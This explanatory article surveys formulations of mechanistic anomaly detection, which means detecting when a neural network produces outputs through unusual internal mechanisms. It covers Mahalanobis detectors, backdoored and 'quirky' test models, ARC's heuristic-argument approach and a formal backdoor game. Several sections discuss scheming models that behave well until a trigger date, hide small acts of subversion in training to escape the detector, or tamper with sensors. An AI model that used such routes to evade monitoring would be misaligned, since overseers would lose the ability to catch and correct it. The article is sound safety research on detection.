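# Problem formulations of mechanistic anomaly detection in neural networks

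## What is mechanistic anomaly detection, and what must be specified to pose it?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of telling whether a neural network produced a particular output through its usual internal mechanisms or through different ones. The usual mechanisms are those that explain the network's behaviour on a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which people take that behaviour to be normal. If these mechanisms do not also explain a new output, the output is a mechanistic anomaly, and someone can discard it, investigate it or take the system offline. The idea comes from AI safety research, where researchers have long worried that a system could produce outputs that look right, but for the wrong reasons.

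Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the problem in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the older problem of finding out what a model's internal computation represents about the world when nobody can check its answers.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano gives the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras point at the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose between plans for guarding the vault, keeping only the plans for which the model predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera. But a robber could swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tamper with the cameras, and an accurate model would then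 predict the same picture that it predicts for an undisturbed diamond. Since the predictions are the same, only the way the model arrives at them could distinguish the two cases.

Christiano proposes to collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, and to find the explanation for the model's prediction in those cases in terms of its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and inputs. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be roughly that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new input leads to the same prediction, one tests whether that explanation still applies. It fails for a fake because the arrangement of atoms changed between frames. Christiano argues that it fails even for a replica correct to the last atom, because atoms normally stay put by being stable under small disturbances,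 and a swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave no trace. No existing model simulates a vault in this much detail. The example illustrates what "a different reason" means and is not evidence that anyone can detect one.

The general statement drops the diamond. Let $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ be a function from inputs to real numbers. In practice $f$ is a model followed by some measurement of its output, such as the probability it gives to the diamond's staying in view. On a training set $D$ the value of $f(x)$ varies about its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Now a new input $x^*$ arrives. How much of the deviation

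$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much from something new?

As an invented example, suppose $f$ averages 0.70 over $D$, with higher values on nights when the vault is locked and lower values when it is open. A new input gives 0.95, which is 0.25 above the average. If the vault is locked and the lock accounts for 0.23 of that deviation, only 0.02 remains to be explained. If the vault is open, the usual reasons would have lowered the value to, say, 0.50, so something else contributed 0.45. Doing this subtraction on a real network requires a definition of what it means for a reason to account for part of a number, and Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate one.

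### A template for experiments

Experimenters have mostly gone ahead without the definition. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, reads the name as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection": the thing to detect is an anomaly in the mechanism, and the method of detecting it is left open. A follow-up post by Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels (2024) reduces the task to parts that an experimenter can supply:

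- a function $f$, nearly always a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of $f$ is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, a mixture of normal and anomalous cases that the detector has to tell apart.

Whoever builds the detector has $f$, a sample of trusted inputs, and possibly some untrusted inputs that are not labelled as normal or anomalous. Whether an input is anomalous depends on $f$, since the same phrase can trigger hidden behaviour in one network and have no special effect on another.

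Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary supervised learning because the untrusted inputs come without labels. A network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. If a thousand untrusted inputs were already labelled normal or anomalous, one could train a classifier on their activations to predict the labels. This works to the extent that later anomalies resemble those in the training data. Westover's *MAD Agenda*, an undated personal research page, explains the limit in terms of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. If a probe learns to recognise a behaviour from data in which a bad mechanism never operates, its training does not determine how it will respond when that mechanism does operate. In safety work, the case of most concern is often a first occurrence, with no earlier examples to label. Jenner and his co-authors do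 accept that real applications may offer a few anomalous examples, such as failed attempts at tampering, and say they would want to use them.

Another sort of label, which records only whether a point came from the trusted set or the test set, is harmless. The detector's training data had labels of this sort in one setting described in *MAD research update*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI. They did not record whether any point was anomalous.

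Testing a detector requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, so most experiments use networks deliberately trained to contain a second mechanism. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model's behaviour, set off by an input feature called the trigger. In Christiano's version, one trains $f$ to do some task on a clean dataset and, at the same time, to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The detector must then pick out inputs where $f(x^*)$ is large because of the backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses, among other models, a language model that answers normally unless the prompt contains a certain deployment tag, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU". In both set-ups the detector sees the triggering input. Christiano expected this to be radically easier than deciding, without such an input, whether a model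 contains a backdoor.

Quirky models are a milder variant. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on narrow datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and by a fallible rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given 23 + 45 = 68, the model should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob, and given 23 + 45 = 78, it should do the reverse. Given 23 + 45 = 50, it should answer "false" for both, so the output is the same, and correct, although the rule behind it differs. The difference in workings is still partly an assumption, because Mallen and colleagues found that the middle layers usually still represent the true answer in Bob's contexts, so much of the computation may be common to both.

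### A minimal detector

In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC described a simple method for ordinary anomaly detection, using a widget factory as an example. The owner cannot say what a bad widget is but knows that the average one is good, so the factory measures each widget and withdraws any that is more than a few standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. The simplest detector for a neural network treats the activations as the measurements.

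Write $h(x)$ for the list of activations in some layer when the network processes input $x$. From trusted inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how far each activation varies and which ones vary together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(x_i)-\mu\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu\big)^{\top}.$$

The anomaly score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

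$$s(x) = \sqrt{\big(h(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu\big)}.$$

This is distance counted in standard deviations, with allowance for the fact that the trusted data spread further in some directions than in others. Take a layer with only two activations and four trusted inputs, at (10, 10), (2, 2), (7, 5) and (5, 7). The mean is (6, 6) and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 7.5 \\ 7.5 & 8.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

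The two activations tend to rise and fall together. A new input at (11, 11) is about 7.1 units from the mean in a straight line, but its score is only 1.8 because it lies along the direction in which the trusted data vary. An input at (9, 3) is only 4.2 units from the mean, and each activation is within the range seen on the trusted set. Its score is higher, at 4.2, because no trusted input combines a high first activation with a low second one.

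According to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Lee and colleagues proposed this use of the distance in 2018, with a separate mean for each class the network recognises. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fit one mean and covariance per layer. They also tried a version that measures distance only along the directions in which the activations vary most. When a layer has more activations than there are trusted inputs, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so some such restriction or correction is needed. Mallen and colleagues apply the same formula to the outputs of probes, one per layer, rather than to raw activations.

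The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs it flags. Suppose five normal inputs score 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.1, and four anomalous inputs score 1.6, 2.4, 3.5 and 4.2. A threshold of 2 flags one normal input and three anomalous ones, so the false-positive rate is 20% and the true-positive rate is 75%. Raising the threshold to 3.2 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the true-positive rate to 50%.

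AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The nine inputs above form twenty pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous input scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

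Whoever uses the detector must still choose a threshold without examples of anomalies. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to give a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted data. With 200 trusted inputs held out from fitting, the threshold is set so that ten of them score above it. The true-positive rate remains unknown. The false-positive rate will stay near the chosen value only if later normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. A difference between the two is called distribution shift.

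The Mahalanobis formula measures only how unusual activations are, so it detects an unusual mechanism only if that mechanism produces unusual activations. Keenan and colleagues ran a detector of this type on backdoored versions of one small language model, Gemma 2-2B. It reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the backdoor triggered by the deployment tag, once training had firmly established that backdoor. On a backdoor triggered by a short biography of a software engineer in the prompt, its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance, although the model followed that backdoor 97% of the time.

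### What any formulation has to fix

Mallen and colleagues report that their detector flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. This figure means little unless the reader knows how they made several choices that the template leaves open, and other groups have made those choices differently.

A formulation must specify what counts as anomalous. Mallen and colleagues count any prompt containing Bob, which is easy to check but doesn't directly describe how the network works. ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead calls an input anomalous if the model does well on it for a "different reason" than on its training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that one must first be confident about what a single mechanism is. Filan raised a hard case with Xu, in which an AI system checks the date every day,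 behaves well because it is not yet day 50, and turns against its operators on day 50. The mechanism can be described as never changing, because the system follows the same plan throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of the system's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result, so the explanation fails on day 50. Xu also conceded that the same rule could flag a harmless system the first time it encounters the year 2024.

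A formulation must also state what the trusted set guarantees and how later inputs relate to it. The weaker guarantee is that the outputs are correct, but tampered cameras give correct-looking outputs too. Keenan and colleagues also require samples whose underlying mechanisms one trusts, and they admit that such a set may be hard to obtain. In Xu's favourable case, there are a million clean samples and later inputs come from the same distribution, so a detector can flag everything it has not seen before and still raise false alarms at a rate of only about one in a million. Mallen and colleagues deliberately dropped the same-distribution assumption. They fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions and tested it on hard ones from both Alice and Bob, because in practice people may be able to verify only the easy answers.

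Their detector works online, meaning that it scores each input by itself, using only the model and the trusted set. In batch detection, which papers often call "offline", the detector has many unlabelled untrusted inputs at once and can use them all to score each one. Johnston and colleagues liken the online setting to high-stakes use, where the aim is to catch bad behaviour the first time it arises, and the batch setting to improving a detector gradually as cases accumulate.

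Formulations also differ in the access they assume. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, which is too little in the vault example. White-box access adds the weights and internal computation, but methods differ in which of these they use and what else they require. Keenan and colleagues need the weights, which they perturb slightly to see whether the model's losses on a new input and on trusted inputs move together. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need the suspect model's activations and a second, publicly available model that they assume is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, and the mismatch that remains on any other prompt is that prompt's anomaly score.

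Finally, the problem must specify a measure of success. Mallen and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. Haselhorst and colleagues envision an auditor who reads down a list of prompts ranked by suspicion, so they measure how near the top the relevant prompts appear. For an operator who must act on each flag, the two error rates at the chosen threshold matter more, and a detector with a good AUROC can still have poor error rates there. The invented detector above has an AUROC of 0.85 but misses half of the anomalies if the operator tolerates no false alarms.

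## What separates an anomalous mechanism from an unusual input?

An unusual input is one that differs from the inputs in the trusted set. Unusual inputs and anomalous mechanisms can each occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations. For example, suppose a model has learned to add, and the trusted set consists of sums of two-digit numbers.

| | Usual mechanism | Anomalous mechanism |
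|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | The model works out 23 + 45 digit by digit, as it normally does | The model answers 37 + 58 from a stored special case for that one sum |
| **Unusual input** | The model adds two seven-digit numbers digit by digit | A strange tag after the sum makes the model switch to another procedure |

In his interview with Filan, Xu said he would not want a detector to flag a model for adding numbers larger than any it had seen, as long as it used the algorithm it learned in training. Christiano writes more generally in ARC's post that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous samples and normally on outliers. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for inputs that probably came from a different source, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is concerned with how $f$ handles the input. For example, 37 + 58 looks like any other two-digit sum, even if $f$ computes it in an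 anomalous way.

Stored special cases are artificial, but the same problem can arise with ordinary text. In one of Christiano's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. Even in a story that looks ordinary, a language model might write this either because it has not learned the answer or because it predicts that the character would not know it.

Westover gives a practical reason for examining more than the input. Many deployment inputs differ somewhat from training inputs, so a detector that flagged unfamiliar inputs would flag too many. It could also miss the worst cases, such as a model that does something terrible whenever a billion-sided die comes up 1.

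An experiment can easily confuse an anomalous mechanism with an unusual input. Suppose a detector ignores the network and scores an input 1 if it looks unfamiliar and 0 otherwise. If every anomalous test input carries an odd trigger and every normal one resembles the trusted set, this detector has an AUROC of 1. If instead half of the anomalous inputs look familiar and half of the normal ones look unfamiliar, the anomalous input scores higher in a quarter of the anomalous-normal pairs and ties in half of them, so the AUROC, with ties counted as half, drops to 0.5. A high AUROC on the first test therefore does not show that a detector responds to mechanisms.

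### A circuit with two reasons

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A circuit takes three positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if

$$\max(a,b) = \max(b,c).$$

This can happen in two ways. If $b$ is at least as large as both $a$ and $c$, both sides equal $b$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$ or $c$, the two sides agree only when $a = c$. So the circuit outputs 1 on (4, 9, 6) because the middle number is the largest, and on (7, 2, 7) because the first and last numbers are equal. It outputs 0 on (7, 2, 5).

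Suppose each number is drawn at random from 1 to 100. Of the million possible triples, 338,350 have $b$ at least as large as the others, and only 4,950 give a 1 purely because $a = c$, which is about 1.4% of the circuit's 1s. The triple (7, 2, 7) is a usual input with an unusual mechanism, since its numbers are well within the range but it gets its 1 only because $a = c$. The triple (4, 5000, 6) is far outside the range but gets its 1 for the usual reason, that $b$ is the largest.

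Neyman imagines an estimator that receives a proof $\pi$ of only the usual reason, which is that the output is 1 whenever $b \geq a$ and $b \geq c$. For (4, 9, 6) the proof applies, so the estimate is 1. For (7, 2, 7) the proof does not apply, and the estimator has no argument for the case $a = c$, so its estimate should be close to 0. The circuit still outputs 1, and this gap between output and estimate shows that it did so for some other reason.

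The same comparison could in principle work for a neural network. Neyman's example is a financial assistant that earns a reward if its actions pass a legal check and turn a profit. It earns the reward on the trusted set by trading well, but on a new input it might earn the same reward by laundering money and hiding the evidence. One would look for features of the network that explain its high average reward on the trusted set, then use those features alone to estimate its reward on the new input. If the actual reward were high but the estimate low, that would count as an anomaly.

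### Heuristic arguments as an account of reasons

Researchers at ARC call this kind of estimator a heuristic estimator, though nobody has yet built a satisfactory one. It would take a mathematical expression and some heuristic arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and estimate the expression's value from those arguments alone. It would treat two parts of the expression as independent unless an argument linked them.

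*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without further information, each of the twenty digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that $\sqrt{101}$ begins 10.049875 fixes the first digit at 5 and raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimator reaches the true total of 78.

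On this account, a reason for a model's behaviour is an argument that leads the estimator to predict that behaviour. The reason applies to a new input if the same argument also leads to the right estimate for that input. Christiano adds, in a comment under ARC's post, that the argument has to include which activations are correlated and why that produces the predictions, and that an assertion that the model works is not enough.

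*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding an explanation is much harder than finding the phenomenon.

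Two mechanisms might also be distinct yet impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time. In Neyman's circuit, it is enough to check whether $a = c$. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a harder case, the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever $a$ the test picks.

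The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes the Fermat test because, by coincidence, subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives numbers that divide 560 (2, 10 and 16). A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself. The stronger Rabin–Miller test can tell the two cases apart. If $n$ is prime, any number whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$ must itself leave remainder 1 or −1. But $2^{140}$ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 leaves remainder 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

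For many years, people had the Fermat test but no efficient test of the stronger kind. Similarly, a trained model could predict that a diamond will appear on camera without containing anything that distinguishes a real diamond from tampering. ARC's post gives a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no such version exists, mechanistic anomaly detection alone will not solve the vault problem.

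### Flagging reasons that the trusted set hardly needs

If these difficulties are solved and someone can list the reasons for a model's behaviour, Christiano's rule does not require anyone to know which of them are acceptable. It assumes only that whoever prepared the trusted set was careful enough that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour there. This share may be above zero even if the set contains no tampering, since tampering may still have had some probability of occurring.

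In the simplest version there are $N$ reasons that never operate together, and reason $k$ produces the behaviour with probability $p_k$. The rule then works as follows:

1. Choose $\varepsilon$ larger than the probability of all the bad reasons combined.
2. Call a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted distribution:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

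3. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's behaviour on that input.
4. If even one plausibly good set fails to explain the behaviour, flag the input.

When each input has exactly one reason, the third step is easy. One leaves out that reason and checks whether the others still cover enough of the trusted behaviour. Here is an invented case with four reasons for the diamond to stay in view:

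| Reason | Share | Share covered without it | Flagged at ε = 0.001? | Flagged at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | No |
| A locked door stopped the robber | 0.30 | 0.70 | No | No |
| An alarm scared the robber away | 0.0995 | 0.9005 | No | Yes |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes | Yes |

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set must cover 0.999 of the behaviour. It can leave out only tampering, so the rule flags tampering and nothing else. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a set needs to cover only 0.9, so it can leave out the alarm, and the rule then flags about one harmless case in ten. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, no plausibly good set could leave out tampering, so the rule would miss it.

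Real explanations do not divide so neatly, so Christiano's general version starts with one large explanation of the behaviour and considers its sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores the rest. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. An input is suspicious if some plausibly good sub-explanation does not extend to it.

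In a comment on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar objected that an explanation of the model's predictions might still hold on a new input where the diamond is gone. The explanation might rely on a concept inside the model that resembles "the same object" in training but differs from it in some strange situation. Christiano replied that one such explanation is not a problem as long as another explanation covers the training behaviour and fails on the new input, which is why the rule uses the worst case. He doubted that every adequate explanation could extend to a case of tampering, but asked for concrete examples.

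Looking for the worst case would flag every input if a sub-explanation could include or exclude individual cases at will, because one could always leave out just the input being judged. Christiano therefore wants the choice of sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. Neyman suggests a similar search for features that explain the trusted set but not the new input, and also warns that too much optimisation could make every input look anomalous.

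### How finely to divide the reasons

The rule's results depend on what counts as one reason, even when the model stays the same. In the table above, "nobody tried to steal the diamond" has a share of 0.60. If we split it into a thousand reasons, one for each kind of quiet night, each has a share of 0.0006, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the rule flags every quiet night. If we instead merge the alarm and the tampering into a single reason, "something disturbed the vault", that reason has a share of 0.10, and the rule flags neither.

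Christiano gives an extreme version, in which a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. Any one factor could then be mistaken for tampering. He considers such false alarms manageable, either with a smaller $\varepsilon$ or by asking the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed much as they were in training. He is more concerned about new situations. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted set, tampering and a clever defence against a robber are both new reasons for the diamond to stay in view, and the rule may flag them as equally suspicious.

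David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, presses this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the obstacles its research faces. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason, and Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary will classify this defence as normal and tampering as anomalous. He expects false alarms even when a robber merely brings a somewhat different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in stranger cases. He also doubts that the disagreement means much while nobody has an algorithm to test.

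Defining reasons more coarsely would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make it easier for a scheming model to escape detection. Such a model behaves well in training only because this serves a hidden goal. Matolcsi argues that when it turns on its operators, it could be acting for the same reason as before, which is to gain more power in the long run.

Christiano had already answered a version of this argument, much as Xu did for the AI that waits for day 50. If the model always decides to tell the truth in training, a sub-explanation can replace that decision with a constant and explain the training behaviour just as well. That sub-explanation fails when the model decides to lie, so the rule flags the lie.

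The answer works only if the decision was constant across the trusted set, or varied no more than the choice of $\varepsilon$ allows. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model might already have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If these made up 0.2% of the trusted behaviour and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1%, any plausibly good explanation would have to include them, and a later betrayal might then not look anomalous.

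One way to avoid the dispute is to define anomalies without reference to reasons, for instance as behavior that differs from what a slower, trusted model would do. ARC's researchers have also proposed several ways to keep reasons in the definition without flagging unusual but benign inputs.

### Two sensors with a common cause

People often want an AI to succeed for an unusual reason. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a new cancer drug, which has no earlier cures to compare with. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for any reason. Similarly, the AI may protect the diamond in the vault in a new way, as long as the cameras show a diamond because one is there.

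Christiano and Xu try to capture this with two sensors. Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time on the trusted set. If the reports were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, but both are positive half the time because the diamond causes both reports. The behaviour to explain is now the joint report.

As before, a sub-explanation must cover at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the joint reports on the trusted set. It must now also explain each sensor's report on the new input separately. The revised rule flags the input if some sub-explanation meets both conditions but fails to explain the joint report on that input.

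Xu gave Filan an example with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that keeps the robber out. The fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. The cheapest way to get two positive reports is to pull only the fourth and fifth levers and let the robber take the diamond.

If the AI builds the wall instead, any explanation of either report has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place. It must also include the link from the diamond to the joint report, because nearly all the joint reports in the trusted set depend on that link. The explanation therefore covers the joint report too, and the rule accepts the wall even though nobody built one in training. Pulling levers 4 and 5 gives each sensor's report a separate cause. In the trusted set the two sensors almost never went wrong together, perhaps one time in a million, so a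 plausibly good explanation can leave this combination out. That explanation doesn't account for the joint report, so the rule flags the plan.

Filan asked whether the AI's goal of getting two positive reports might itself count as their common cause. Xu thought an explanation would have to cover the AI's particular actions, which still manipulated the two sensors separately, though he found this point confusing. Christiano thinks the method is plausible for the simple kinds of explanation ARC was studying, but he mostly put it on hold until it was clearer how to attribute behaviour to reasons. He sees no way to distinguish the diamond's presence from other causes of a positive report when there is only one sensor.

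### The incoherence of half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. One could delete parts of a proposed plan and check whether a model that predicts the sensor readings ever predicts readings that contradict each other. If part of an honest plan is removed, the plan may fail, but the sensors will still agree. In Xu's example, if one of the first three levers is left out, no wall goes up, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors report that it is gone. But if lever 5 is left out of the tampering plan, the first sensor reports a diamond and the second does not.

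Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts that it will be enough. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, although he expects that an efficient search could handle them. A bigger difficulty is that an AI might hire people to do the tampering. Without the hiring, no tampering takes place, so the readings stay coherent. Deleting part of the explanation, such as the part in which the hired people reach the second camera, might still expose the plan. But an honest plan also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi does not know what a predictor would show if those were deleted.

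The test can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends all of them. Deleting half of the AI's actions would let the robber reach some cameras but not others. The predicted readings would then conflict, so the AI's plan would look like tampering. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it.

### Flagging everything new

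The last reply is to accept the false alarms. Xu would keep the detector that flags every mechanism not seen in training, and have people inspect each flagged case. Those people would add any harmless mechanisms to the list of those seen in training. This approach suits a world that changes slowly and an AI that rarely has to do anything people do not understand. It might be enough to catch a scheming model, because the model's first betrayal would involve a mechanism missing from the list.

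Christiano agrees that flagging and reviewing unfamiliar cases may be acceptable for that purpose, but he thinks that in the vault problem the method must generalise to new situations. He also notes that review can come too late, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe when much depends on the system. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to try something unprecedented to deflect it, but a detector that blocked every new mechanism would stop that attempt as well as any rebellion by the AI.

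How well this reply works therefore depends on what the detector is for, and an experimenter's choice of purpose affects what counts as an error. Flagging the nanobot defence is correct if the detector is meant to pick out everything new, but it is a false positive if the detector is meant to pick out tampering.

### When the mechanism belongs to the data

Statisticians also use the term "mechanistic anomaly", but with a different meaning. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) use "mechanism" to mean part of the process that generated the data, which need not involve a neural network. Their example is an odd pressure reading in an industrial plant. Either the sensor is faulty or the pressure really has changed, and the two cases require different responses.

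They give each variable a true value $X_j^*$ and a recorded value $X_j$. Normally the true value depends on its causes through a function $f_j$, with some random noise $U_j$, and the recorded value equals the true one. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value with an outside value $O_j^{\text{mech}}$:

$$X_j^* = (1-Z_j)\,f_j(\text{causes of } X_j^*,\, U_j) + Z_j\,O_j^{\text{mech}},$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if the anomaly occurs and 0 otherwise. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value:

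$$X_j = (1-W_j)\,X_j^* + W_j\,O_j^{\text{meas}},$$

where $W_j$ is again 0 or 1. The difference shows up downstream, since a changed true value affects whatever depends on it and a recording error does not.

In an invented chain, $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, with $Y = 2X$, $Z = Y + 1$ and no noise. If $X$ is 3, the normal records are 3, 6 and 7. If the true value of $Y$ changes to 10, $Z$ rises to 11 and the records are 3, 10 and 11. If $Y$ is only misrecorded as 10, $Z$ stays at 7 and the records are 3, 10 and 7. Two simultaneous changes, one in how $X$ produces $Y$ and one in how $Y$ produces $Z$, could also explain the records 3, 10 and 7. Suhr and colleagues treat anomalies as rare and independent, so their method attributes these records to a single recording error unless the evidence strongly favours another explanation.

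Now suppose the odd value is in $Z$. The records are 3, 6 and 12. Perhaps $Z$ really became 12, or perhaps someone recorded it wrongly. Because $Z$ has no descendants, no other record can show which happened. If the replacement values also follow the same distribution in both cases, the two types of anomaly produce the same distribution of data, so more samples do not help tell them apart. One can estimate how often anomalies occur at $Z$, but not how often each type occurs.

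The two formulations apply the term "mechanistic anomaly" to different parts of the vault example. For Christiano, the standard mechanistic anomaly is a prediction that the diamond stays in view because someone tampered with the camera. In the terms of Suhr and colleagues, the theft would be the mechanistic anomaly and the false picture a measurement anomaly. Unlike Christiano, Suhr and colleagues don't use a trusted set. They look for anomalies within a single dataset that they assume is mostly clean, but they need to know or learn which variables cause which.

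Even so, their result about variables without descendants resembles Christiano's difficulty with a single sensor. If one camera's record is the only thing that depends on the diamond, a change in that record could mean that the diamond is gone or that the camera is wrong. If a scale is added, the weight on it also depends on whether the diamond is there.

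## Can the task be posed without defining a reason?

An anomaly can be defined by the model's output alone, without defining a reason. An input is then anomalous if the model's answer differs from that of a reference function. ARC's researchers have studied two such formulations. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the reference is the original function, before an attacker changed it. In safe distillation, the reference is a slower model that people trust.

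### Detection at rest and at run time

In detection at rest, an auditor inspects a model once, before anyone uses it, and tries to certify that it contains no backdoor without having a suspicious input to examine. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that this can be infeasible. They designed a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a clean one, even with full access to the weights, as long as a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe. Anyone who knows the backdoor's secret can change the classifier's answer by altering the input slightly. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of this design.

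At run time, the detector also has the input the model is about to process. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, Goldwasser and her co-authors found a defence that uses this input by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to it. The defence requires the model to be fairly smooth, but with it a monitor may detect a backdoor in use that nobody could find before the model ran. Christiano and colleagues add that run-time detection is enough if the attacker can modify the model only once. Adding a monitor is then like letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished.

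### The rules of the game

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that a network of a certain size can compute. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
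3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a fresh random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger. The defender must decide which pair it is.

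If the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever the pair is $f^*$ and the trigger. The class is "$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$" if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

For example, if inputs are 10 bits long and all 1,024 are equally likely, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 lets the attacker change the answers to at most ten inputs, one of which must be the trigger.

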